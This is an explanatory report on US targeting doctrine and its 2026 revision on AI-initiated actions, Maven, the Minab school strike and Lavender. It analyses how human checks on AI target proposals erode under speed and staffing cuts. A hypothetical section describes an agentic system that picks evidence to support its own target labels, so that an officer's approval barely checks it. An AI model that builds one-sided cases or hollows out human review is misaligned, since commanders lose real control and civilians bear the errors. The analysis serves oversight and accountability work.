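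Suppose the lead agent for a targeting publication starts with this sentence: "An analyst must check every target the software proposes against an independent source before sending it for approval."

The first comments arrive informally, while the team is still drafting. An editor, citing house style, changes "must" to "should". A command asks what "independent" means when most of its sensors feed the same software. The team has 90 days for the whole publication and does not want to spend two weeks on a definition, so it writes "a second source" instead. The sentence now reads, "An analyst should check every target the software proposes against a second source before sending it for approval." Under this wording, the second source can be another video feed on which the same software has already drawn its boxes.

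In the formal 60-day round, a service reports in a major comment that its analysts could not check all of the 600 targets the software proposed each night of its last exercise. Another command wants to keep the word "every" and marks its comment critical, but staff downgrade it because the memo it needs from a general does not arrive in time. The working group votes seven to five for the sentence "An analyst should check targets the software proposes against a second source when time permits."

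Several members are still unhappy, so the doctrine division allows one more round of comments. A commenter notes that some headquarters have no analyst at night and use a second program to cross-check. The final text is "The targeting process should include a check against a second source when time permits."

Nobody proposed removing the human check, and each objection was reasonable. Yet a headquarters could comply with the published sentence by having two programs check each other, with no person looking at the truck. The doctrine division posts the working group's results, including votes and unresolved issues, on a site that requires a Pentagon access card, so a researcher without a card would see only the published sentence.

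### How the services write theirs

The Army's Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, handles broad subjects, while specialist schools called centers of excellence write the details. Army doctrine publications set out principles, field manuals cover tactics and procedures, and Army techniques publications explain particular ways to do a task. A rule on checking the brigade's truck-finding software would probably appear in a techniques publication from the intelligence or artillery school.

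Richard Creed, who heads the directorate, says in the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* (2026) that new techniques publications prompt his staff to re-examine the broader field manuals. An inspector who reads only the field manual may therefore be reading older guidance.

The Air Force centralizes its doctrine work in the LeMay Center at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama, whose commander reports to the service's chief of staff. On 1 May 2026 the center released six revised publications. According to the Air Force, the targeting publication adopted 50 revised definitions from its joint counterpart. Wording settled in a joint working group can therefore soon reach a service's own manuals. The publication on countering weapons of mass destruction now includes considerations on artificial intelligence.

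The U.S. Air Force had already issued a separate document on AI, *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), last published on 8 April 2025. A doctrine note gives guidance on a new subject before it has become established in the main publications. Someone judging Air Force practice would find it useful to trace which passages on human judgment have since moved into publications such as the one on targeting, where planners are more likely to look.

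The commandant of the Marine Corps signs the service's top publications. The best known, *Warfighting*, dates from 1997. It is short and philosophical, and has lasted partly because it mentions so little equipment. Marine writers at Quantico, Virginia, produce the more detailed manuals beneath it. The Navy Warfare Development Center in Norfolk manages naval doctrine, but separate centers for aviators, surface crews and submariners develop much of the tactical guidance, and much of that is classified. Public documents therefore reveal less about how a ship's crew uses AI than about how an Army brigade does.

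### Quicker routes

When 100 days is too long, an urgent change to joint doctrine can go through in about six weeks. The doctrine division has seven working days to decide whether a request qualifies and normally gives the writers 14 days to produce a draft. Services and commands then have three working days to comment or object, and a working group meets within another ten. Danger to personnel is one ground for an urgent change, and new "senior leader guidance" is another. A defence secretary who wanted doctrine to allow faster approval of AI-proposed targets could therefore use this procedure.

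A joint doctrine note temporarily fills a gap in doctrine but is not itself approved doctrine. It normally takes 100 days to produce, and a proposal needs the backing of only a colonel or civilian equivalent. The division reviews each note every year and can move its content into a full publication or withdraw it. Notes may cover techniques for emerging capabilities, so guidance on a new AI tool could well appear there first. A unit with no other guidance will probably treat a note as if it were binding.

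Below this level, the services exchange methods in short bulletins on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), and the Navy uses tactical memoranda similarly. A joint center run by the services writes TTPs that several of them share. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, also at Fort Leavenworth, collects observations from units and publishes handbooks that officers can use long before a manual changes. Because fewer people review these products, they spread both good checking habits and shortcuts quickly.

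### AI tools in the writing of doctrine

Army doctrine writers now use generative AI. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes the doctrine directorate's plan, which begins with basic AI training for everyone. Each division also gets one expert, whom the Army calls a "master gunner", and the course for new doctrine writers will teach them how to use AI. The directorate is working with companies on a purpose-built tool, mainly to help the understaffed specialist schools.

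The uses so far are modest. One tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a job that could once take days. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the plan's two designers, recalls entering some early thoughts and getting back three paragraphs, from which the writers kept one sentence. He also told Task & Purpose, for its article *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, that he gives the software 10 to 30 reports at a time and asks what they have in common. The reports come from a database that includes written versions of weekly briefings on the war in Ukraine. The writers began with CamoGPT, an Army system, and now also use approved versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

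Estimates of how much time AI saves vary. In KGUN 9's *How AI is helping US Army doctrine writers create training manuals faster*, Adam Wells, who writes doctrine at Fort Huachuca in Arizona, says a document used to take two to two and a half years and the new field manual on intelligence is taking 11 months. McMahan speaks of "shaving at the margins". Wells's figure is probably right for that manual, but AI may not explain all of the saving. The Joint Staff also roughly halved its schedule by rewriting its procedure.

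Like the analyst with the truck, the writers review what a machine proposes. Creed's rule is that humans will check every line. McMahan told Task & Purpose that the most common error is an invented source, such as a 1994 journal article by a Colonel Jones that turns out not to exist. Such errors are fairly easy to catch. Stenson reports a harder case, in which the software based a test question on an outdated manual and the error was noticed only because the person writing the test knew the subject.

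A changed "must" would be even harder to spot, particularly in a passage that someone had asked the software to simplify. An easy safeguard would be to have a person compare every "must", "should" and "may" in the old and new texts. Wells would also like AI to sort reviewers' comments better. This would save a lot of dull work, but a program that groups or ranks comments would influence which objections the adjudicator reads closely.

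### Whether doctrine shapes behaviour or records it

How doctrine is written matters for human control only if doctrine affects what people do. Public data on how many officers read the manuals, let alone follow them, are hard to find, so the evidence on this is indirect.

Doctrine can shape the behaviour of officers who never read it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep a list of approved tasks for joint forces, and every task cites a joint publication as its main source. Commanders must draw on that list when they decide which tasks are essential to their mission, and staffs use it for training and readiness reports. If a publication makes a human check part of a task, that check can become part of exercises and inspections. Wells told KGUN 9 that in the Army, outdated doctrine leads to outdated training.

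Officers also seem not to read doctrine much. In its newsletter, the U.S. Air Force urges airmen to discuss doctrine with their teammates and asks units to link to it on their websites, which suggests that not everyone already consults it. McMahan uses AI partly to simplify Army text to the reading level of a final-year high school student. Even officers who have read doctrine may depart from it.

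The Army's recent experience with drones suggests that doctrine often records what units have already learned. Creed told the U.S. Army that most work over the past year had gone into fielding systems and learning to use them, and that as units gain expertise, "we can better determine what the doctrine should say". In March 2026 the techniques publication on small drones had still not been published, although soldiers had been flying them for years. Joint doctrine also follows the capabilities it covers, because the Joint Staff insists that those capabilities already exist.

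Some in Congress think the military is too slow to record lessons in doctrine. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in US training and doctrine as one of several weaknesses, alongside thin munitions stocks and slow procurement. The criticism is a single clause in a document that argues for more money, and the committee gives no examples there. Units may also know a lesson well before it reaches a manual. Still, the complaint fits the age of the publications, and it makes sense only if senators believe that doctrine affects how forces fight.

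The two views are easier to reconcile if one looks at when a technology arrived. The first units to get a new tool develop habits for using it, and doctrine writers later collect the ones that seem to work into a manual. Schools then teach those habits to people who had no part in inventing them. Later explanations of doctrinal change will complicate this account, but it fits the drone case well. If the brigade's night shift keeps skipping the second look at scores above 85 and nothing visibly goes wrong, a doctrine writer may record that as good practice. People who want to preserve the second look would do best to argue for it while the first units are still writing their local procedures, before the 300 days begin.

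## Where AI enters targeting and what the 2026 doctrine revision changed

An officer would look first in JP 3-60, the joint publication on targeting, to find out who must check the brigade's truck-finding software. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision that anticipates AI starting some actions while people watch. How much this changes depends on which actions AI starts, because only a few of the many steps in targeting commit anyone to an attack.

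### The joint targeting cycle

US forces use "deliberate" targeting against things they know about early enough to plan for, such as a bridge or an air-defence headquarters. Joint doctrine divides the work into six phases, though staffs often run several at once or go back to an earlier one.

| Phase | What people did before | What software can do now | Decision left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
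| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander and staff wrote down what attacks should achieve and avoid | Summarise intelligence and draft options | What to aim for, and at what risk |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Analysts studied the enemy, built a file on each target and ranked the files | Search images and reports, propose targets, fill in files, rank them | Whether a target is valid and belongs on the list |
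| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists matched weapons to targets and estimated the damage nearby | Propose matches and run the estimates | Whether the gain justifies the expected harm |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approved a ranked list and the staff assigned units | Draft the list and the assignments | Which targets to attack, and with what |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Units planned the attack, checked the target again and struck | Suggest routes and timings, flag changes near the target | Whether to go ahead and release the weapon |
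| 6. Assessment | Analysts compared images and reports from before and after | Mark visible damage and suggest another strike | Whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it |

AI has probably changed the second phase most. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* traces the Pentagon's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to a 2017 project that used computer vision to sort drone footage. Palantir, which makes Maven, later added other data sources and recommendations for possible moves. Anthropic's Claude was added to the system in late 2024, and commanders can now ask the combined system for a list of targets of a given type, such as radar stations.

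A source who knows Claude's military uses gave CBS News a more modest description. The source said Claude mainly goes through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarises them and picks out what is relevant faster than an analyst could, while targeting itself remains "human-driven". The two accounts are compatible, because even a program that only summarises reports affects which places analysts look at next, and so which targets they develop.

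The later phases have more room to speed up. Air commanders plan daily sorties through a separate air tasking cycle, which has run on a 72-hour timeline for decades. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that decision-support software could shorten this cycle with fewer staff and no loss of quality or human judgment. It also cites Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as saying that humans make the final decisions while AI reduces hours or days of work to seconds. The claim about judgment needs testing, because part of those 72 hours is waiting time, in which a lawyer can reread a file or an analyst can notice that a building has changed hands. A faster schedule keeps such checks only if somebody reserves time for them.

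### Development, validation, approval and release

Targeting involves four jobs done by different people, though public arguments about AI tend to treat them as one. In target development, analysts build the case for attacking something by establishing what it is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and what stands next to it. In validation, staff check that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. In approval, whoever holds strike authority orders or permits the attack. In weapon release, a pilot, gun crew or drone operator fires.

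The Joint Chiefs have long treated target development as dangerous in itself. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, describes a 230-page instruction on target development standards, which warned in bold type that careless development could have "negative strategic repercussions". The mistaken strike on the girls' school in Iran, reportedly based on outdated data, looks like a failure of this kind. If so, the error was in the target information before anyone approved the attack.

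The assurance that a human approves every strike is therefore weaker than it sounds. The approving officer may have had no part in developing the target, and the colleague who validated it may have confirmed fields that software had filled in. An inspector should ask who did each of the four jobs for a particular strike and what was on that person's screen.

### The faster sequence for moving targets

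Forces use dynamic targeting for targets that move or that they find too late for the planned schedule, such as the truck beside the farm. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

An analyst used to find such a truck by watching hours of drone video. Now software draws a box around it in the video, and she decides whether it deserves attention. To fix the target, she used to measure the truck's position by hand and compare the picture with other images and reports. Software can calculate the coordinates and fetch the reports, but someone still has to judge whether the truck is military. Tracking used to mean keeping a camera on the truck and arranging for another drone to take over when the first ran low on fuel. Software can follow the truck and suggest the next drone, but the analyst still has to judge whether the truck on the road at 2:25 is the one that stood by the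 farm at 2:10.

Most of what people mean by the decision to strike happens in the step called "target". Staff validate the truck, choose a weapon, estimate the risk to the farmhouse and obtain approval, so it is often the slowest step. Software can propose the weapon and estimate the risk in seconds, but the commander has to accept or refuse both. In the "engage" step, a crew receives the order and fires, often with coordinates that the software has sent directly to the weapon. Afterwards, someone watches the video to see what the strike hit. A program can label the truck destroyed, but a person decides whether to fire again.

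AI saves the most time in the first three steps, so more trucks reach the fourth, where the same few people have to deal with them. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, cites reports from Gaza in warning that speeding up phases of the targeting cycle encourages people to rely too much on unverified output. Mistakes made in the first three steps are also the hardest to see later. An officer at the fourth step can easily question the choice of weapon but may have no quick way to check whether the truck was labeled correctly.

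### What the April 2026 revision says about AI

Bloomberg disclosed the revision of JP 3-60 on 25 June 2026, after seeing internal documents. Outsiders know the text only through that report and accounts based on it. Attention centred on the phrase "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which the revision presents as an evolution from today's systems with a human in the loop.

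The revised text is most likely unreleased rather than classified, though it could have a classified appendix. None of these accounts calls it classified, and Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, describes it as an internal document that the Pentagon has not officially published. Joint doctrine can be restricted without being classified. A March 2025 chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff has separate categories for publications that require an access card, those with classified appendices, and those that are unclassified but available only on a secret network.

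The revision also seems to anticipate AI-initiated action without permitting it now. Amoussou contrasts current rules, under which a human operator starts each action, with future systems in which AI could start certain steps under supervision. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) also reports that the text stresses that humans initiate actions under the present rules, even though Sputnik, as a Russian state outlet, had reason to make the change sound alarming. It adds that the speed of future war and the progress of America's adversaries might later require fully autonomous systems.

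Wondrasek (2026) goes further in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's blog, claiming that the doctrine already moves the human from initiating strikes to monitoring them. The phrases he quotes do not support this claim. Joint doctrine also could not approve an autonomous weapon by itself, because Directive 3000.09 ranks above it. The passage may well come from a chapter on the future, which the Joint Staff's 2025 manual lets doctrine writers add.

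A forecast in doctrine still has some effect. An office that wants money for such a system can cite it, and a later editor could turn it into a statement of present capability by changing "may" to "can". Pentagon officials had held this view for at least two years. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Craig Martell, then the department's chief digital and AI officer, as doubting that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. At the same event, Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a move from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions.

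A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision came from years of study and drew on lessons from a range of situations. A Pentagon official added that the department's AI tools do not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders keep control of all decisions. Neither statement, as Sputnik and Amoussou relay them, defines "action".

That word matters more than any other in the passage. In the brigade's case, an AI-initiated action could be any of these:

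- sending a drone back for a second look at the truck
- opening a target file on it
- nominating it for a strike
- firing at it unless someone objects

Amoussou's phrase "certain steps" could mean any of the four. Few people would object to the first. The last would make the weapon autonomous and bring it under Directive 3000.09. Opening files and nominating targets fall in between, and the directive does not cover them when the software doing them is separate from a weapon.

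### Comparison with the 2018 edition

The last public edition of JP 3-60, from 2018, assigns targeting to commanders, staff sections and coordination boards, who use computers as tools. The reported revision keeps commanders in authority but adds the possibility that a machine takes the first step. The stated reason is to "increase the tempo of operations". According to Wondrasek, the text says that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and cautions against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but contains no ethical guidelines.

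A warning against over-reliance is useful only if a unit can tell when it is relying too much. The quoted passages give no test for this, such as a minimum time per target or a required second source. An officer could cite the warning to justify a slower check, or the sentence on tempo to justify a faster one.

Wondrasek also notes that the revision's material on civilian harm appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the school strike, which reportedly killed 120 children. The timing is weak evidence that the two are connected. A joint revision nominally takes 300 days, so the writers had probably drafted most of this one before the strike, and the Pentagon had adopted its policy on civilian harm by 2023.

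### From joint doctrine to Air Force guidance

The Air Force released its revised targeting publication, AFDP 3-60, within weeks of the approval of the new joint publication, JP 3-60. The 50 definitions it takes from JP 3-60 probably come from the new edition, although the Air Force does not say which edition it used. The Air Force also added requirements on preventing and responding to civilian harm, incorporated recent changes to dynamic targeting, and clarified how targets move through the air tasking cycle. AFDP 3-60 now defines "target custody", the term airmen use for keeping track of a target's position and identity over time. That definition could settle whether a track maintained by software counts as custody when no person is watching.

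The Air Force's summary of these changes does not mention AI, although the same newsletter does mention it for the publication on weapons of mass destruction. An older edition of *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* had an appendix on "targeting automation". Anyone tracing the joint phrase about AI-initiated action could start with whatever has replaced that appendix, then check whether "system" has replaced "analyst" or "operator" in any of the 50 definitions.

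On 8 June, the U.S. Air Force issued *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), a 17-page instruction for intelligence staff who support targeting in units. Compliance is mandatory, and the instruction is written to be consistent with AFDP 3-60. A definition that started as joint advice in April could therefore shape a compulsory procedure by June. The Air Force put no restrictions on releasing the instruction.

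The Military Targeting Committee brings together the services, commands and intelligence agencies to coordinate joint targeting policy and standards. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs reissued its governing instruction, CJCSI 5140.01D, on 7 August 2026. Such instructions deal mainly with membership and responsibilities, so the date alone is no evidence that the committee has adopted the idea of AI-initiated action. The instruction is more useful for identifying which offices would have to agree. A rule on how much evidence a machine-proposed target needs would more naturally go into the target development standards that Aftergood described.

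### Whether Hegseth's testimony fits the revision

In the spring of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI was not making lethal decisions, according to a CNN story carried by the Oregon station KTVZ. His statement, which was about the present, is consistent with the revised doctrine if a lethal decision means approving an attack or releasing a weapon. By all accounts, the new text leaves both to people for now.

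Hegseth's testimony is harder to defend if "lethal decisions" include earlier choices about whom to consider, such as what a program puts on its target list or leaves off. The Pentagon official's statement to Bloomberg is even harder to defend, because it denies that AI tools "select" targets. That is true only if "select" means making the final choice from the list.

Neither man promised anything about next year. Just Security points out that some weapons that can already run autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones "by doctrine and policy alone". A change in guidance could make Hegseth's sentence untrue for those weapons without any new hardware. The law does little to prevent such a change. Legal experts told CNN that the speed of AI raises new questions about when a human must be involved, and the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions without setting explicit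 limits on where in the process they may use AI.

On 24 June, a day before the Bloomberg report, Schogol of Task & Purpose reported that commanders said AI is there to speed up attacks, not to control them. In the same article, Ross Coffman, a retired Army lieutenant general, said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans, for example with a sensor that detects movement and fires automatically. If Pentagon leaders come to believe that, they will have the reason the revision gives for moving to more autonomous systems.

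### Agentic AI and who takes the initiative

An agentic system is software that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses each step itself. An analyst using an ordinary search tool asks about a truck and gets an answer. An agentic system with the goal "find ammunition carriers in this valley" could flag the truck, request another drone pass, search a year of intelligence reports, write the target file and recommend a missile before any person has thought about the truck.

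Critics of such systems argue that approval then comes too late to amount to control. Before the officer sees the case, the system has already selected which truck to pursue and which questions to ask about it, and has interpreted a blurred shape and a few ambiguous reports as "ammunition carrier, high confidence". *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the American advocacy group ARI, describes a hypothetical officer who authorises a strike in this position while the system logs her approval, and calls her a human in the loop "in name only". ARI worries mainly about time pressure, because people trust a machine's output more readily when they have to hurry. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the same concern from a hearing in Washington on 16 September.

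More time would not fully solve the problem, however. Suppose an agentic system flags 100 trucks as targets, ten of them civilian. If the officer picks her own second source and it shows that eight of the ten are civilian, two civilian trucks go forward to a strike. If the system picks the second source, it may well choose whatever best supports its own label, since its task was to build a case. That source might identify only two of the civilian trucks, and the other eight would go forward. In both situations the officer approves every strike, and may spend ten minutes on each.

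The counterargument is that, however the file was produced, no one can strike the truck until someone with strike authority approves, and that person can refuse or send the file back. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) makes this case about the war with Iran, where it says analysts verify the output, lawyers review it, and Army targeting doctrine keeps commanders as the final approvers. Commanders did not see all the raw evidence before AI either. In 2003, a colonel approved targets from files put together by captains and sergeants, who also decided what to leave out.

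This argument is a good reply to the claim that machines have already taken over the decision to kill, but it is less convincing as a defence of the quality of that decision. The colonel could telephone the captain and ask what made him doubt the file. The next captain would also have made different mistakes, whereas one agentic system can repeat the same misreading in every file it writes, in equally confident prose. But software can keep a full record of what it searched and rejected, which few captains did, and that would help a reviewer who had the time and permission to open it.

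Approval therefore lets a commander veto each strike but gives the commander little say over which cases arrive or what evidence comes with them. Some proposals would protect those earlier choices too. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, published by INSS at the Pentagon's National Defense University, suggests giving AI more latitude in gathering intelligence and classifying sensor data, while requiring immediate human evaluation for designating and engaging targets. This division is clear, but it leaves interpretation to AI, including the step that labeled the truck.

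A suggestion by Eli Talbert, which Wondrasek relays, addresses the problem more directly. The software would hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded her own first judgment and written one sentence explaining it. Someone else would authorise the attack. The House committee's defence bill is broader. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". Such a rule would help the brigade most if it let the analyst first see the truck without the box.

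## How to measure the human check in unit practice

The brigade's SOP, its staffing, its software settings and the rank at which it holds strike authority all affect how closely anyone checks the truck, and an outsider can measure most of them. The Maven Smart System is a good place to start, because its supporters usually promote it by citing how many staff it saves.

### How Maven spread

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters for troops who deploy at short notice, first tried Maven in August 2020. That test did not go especially well, according to CSET, but by 2022 the software was central to how the corps chose targets. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every combatant command had licences. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a March memo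 in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record, a formal status that gives it stable funding.

The best-known figure comes from the corps, where 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure compares how much labour the work took, but not how many wrong targets each staff caught. The two staffs also worked under different conditions, since the corps was practising with new software and the 2003 headquarters was running an invasion.

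Many of the 2,000 people presumably did work that nobody would miss, such as retyping coordinates from one system into another. But each person who handled a target also had a chance to notice something odd about it. A headquarters that removes 99 percent of those people has to assign someone to look for anything odd about a target.

### What the daily target figures count

Reports on Maven often say that its capacity rose from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the Pentagon added large language models. The figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, but accounts of her work disagree about what they count. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes them as targets the system could "process". Hvylya, a Ukrainian site summarising an excerpt from her book, describes American forces as "hitting"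 that many. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* uses "nominate" for the lower figure.

Strike counts from the war with Iran rule out the second reading. The first 24 hours saw a thousand or so attacks, far short of 5,000. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day. That is an average of about 460 a day. The figure of 5,000 is therefore most likely the number of candidate targets the system can handle.

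None of these accounts says how many targets people approved or refused, which is what an auditor needs. If reviewers saw 5,000 candidates and approved 1,000, they refused 4,000, but if the software had already cut the list to 1,000, they may have refused almost none. Manson describes one Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had picked each target. He may not be typical, and an auditor could use refusal logs to check.

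### Minutes per target

Suppose a headquarters has 20 people who only review proposed targets, each working one 12-hour shift a day. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of review time a day. At 1,000 proposals a day, they can spend 14.4 minutes on each target. At 5,000, they can spend 2.9 minutes, and the headquarters would need 100 reviewers to get back to 14.4. The actual time per target would be lower because reviewers also stop for meals and briefings.

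A commander could reasonably defend the 2.9-minute average, because some targets take less time to review than others. If 4,500 of the proposals are tanks in open desert and take a minute each, reviewers have almost 20 minutes for each of the other 500. This works only if someone sorts the targets correctly first. A building that has been on a list of military sites for ten years looks like an easy case, even if the military no longer uses it.

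Local choices change these figures a lot:

- **SOP.** If 3,000 of 5,000 proposals score above the brigade's threshold of 85, the remaining 2,000 get 7.2 minutes each. The average in the review log improves, although 3,000 targets now get no second look.
- **Software default.** Reviewers who insist on ten minutes per target finish 1,440 of 5,000. If the software holds whatever they have not reached, 3,560 targets wait. If it passes them on, 71 percent of the list goes forward unseen.
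- **Strike authority.** A colonel who must approve 1,000 targets alone in 12 hours has 43 seconds for each. Ten captains would have 7.2 minutes each.

Delegation can therefore allow more time for each decision, but it leaves the decision to less experienced officers. Senior officers can also approve planned targets weeks ahead, so a fast first day of war does not prove that they approved in haste. According to the Washington Post's sources, approval usually comes from a three-star commander, or from a higher level for sensitive targets. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration has lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. An auditor would want to know whether lower-ranking officers got more time for each target or just more targets to review.

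### Wrong targets that get through

Time matters because it affects how many errors reviewers catch. A simple formula gives the number they miss:

wrong targets passed = N × e × (1 − d)

N is the number of proposals, e is the share that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers remove. The values below are again illustrative.

| Proposals (N) | Error rate (e) | Share caught (d) | Wrong targets passed |
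|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 80% | 100 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 40% | 300 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 40% | 60 |

From the first row to the third, proposals increase fivefold but the errors passed increase fifteenfold, because tired or hurried reviewers miss 60 percent of errors instead of 20. Experiments on automation bias address the empirical question of how far d really falls under pressure. In the last row the software is five times as accurate, but the headquarters still passes three times as many errors as it did at the slower pace.

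Public data on e are poor. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software has changed since then, and a mislabelled object is not yet a proposed target. The formula also treats errors as independent. If one outdated database supplies both the proposal and the reviewer's evidence, d for that kind of error could be close to zero however long the reviewer looks.

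### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images examined by the Washington Post show that walls had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016.

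Most of what is public about the cause comes from unnamed officials. A preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible, and The New York Times (2026) reported that officers had produced the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. President Trump has continued to doubt that the missile was American. An officer from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, submitted an initial version of the investigation report in April. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the Pentagon would withhold the investigation report until after 3 November at the earliest. The investigation report does not appear to have come out since.

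On these accounts, people had several chances to catch the error:

- **In 2019** an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school. The note went into a tool with no connection to the main targeting database, according to press reports cited in a letter to Hegseth from 25 U.S. senators (2026).
- **In later years** staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Kaine (2026), one of the 25, wrote in a separate letter that they kept revalidating the school as a military target.
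- **Before the strike** intelligence officers should have compared the old data with newer imagery. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer, describes this as the expected practice. Three people familiar with vetting told the Washington Post that the older targets may not have had it.
- **At approval** senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites sources who say they did so for "expediency".

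Nobody has said publicly who approved the target, or whether a lawyer reviewed this particular file.

The 2019 note should not count towards d in the formula. The analyst found the error, but the finding never reached the people building the target list. A unit will overstate how well its checks work if it measures how often its analysts notice problems rather than how often a target then comes off the list.

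AI's role is still disputed. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied coordinates and ranked them. The New York Times reports that Claude does not create targets directly but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest, and that investigators looked into whether any AI model was to blame. A former senior defence official, who would have expected the site to be on a list already, warned the Post against assuming that one was. The public evidence favours this view of how the error began. The false record was years old, and the alerts were built into the software for developing targets, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes. AI could still have contributed by ranking an outdated entry higher or by helping to meet commanders' demand for a long list. Without Maven's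 logs, it would be hard to tell whether it did.

Staff cuts are another suspected cause. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams by 90 percent. These teams help commanders check targets and draw up no-strike lists. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. A former branch chief at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre told the Associated Press that the cuts there stopped work on updating the no-strike lists. He also said the list was known to be out of date while he worked there. The cuts therefore cannot explain how the school got into the database as a military site, though they may well explain why nobody took it out in 2025.

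Central Command has since tightened its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff must also do more to refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. The changes are sensible, but Maven still cannot correct the main intelligence databases, and commanders in February chose to bypass warnings they already had. The new flags will help most if anyone who overrides one has to sign for it and give a reason.

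### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's use of AI in Gaza after October 2023 raises the same questions, and the reported figures are more specific, though all are contested. The Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures to strike, while the Lavender system marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, about 10 percent of them wrongly, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. They also said the army had given officers blanket approval to use Lavender's lists and had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking suspect.

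The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its systems aid human analysis and do not replace it, and called the reported figures "baseless in fact". An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, presents both sides.

If Abraham's figures are right, the list contained about 3,700 wrong names before anyone reviewed it. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or just over 17 twelve-hour shifts. The 20 seconds would be less alarming if other analysts had already examined each person independently, as in the military's account, because the final approval would then be only part of the check. The relevant measure is therefore the total time everyone spent looking at evidence the software had not produced. Outsiders cannot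 settle the dispute without approval logs, which could show that total.

Later work has focused more on how people think when using such systems than on the disputed figures. In a January 2025 piece for the British institute RUSI, summarised by The Cove, Peter Layton argues that using AI skews decisions towards what can be quantified and towards easier targets, and makes users more inclined to act. If he is right, spending more seconds on each name would help less than the formula suggests. The Cove itself argues that the army needed a written procedure whichever figures are correct, because either its checks were too weak for the pace, or they were adequate but it cannot show this to an independent reviewer.

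### Records an auditor should request

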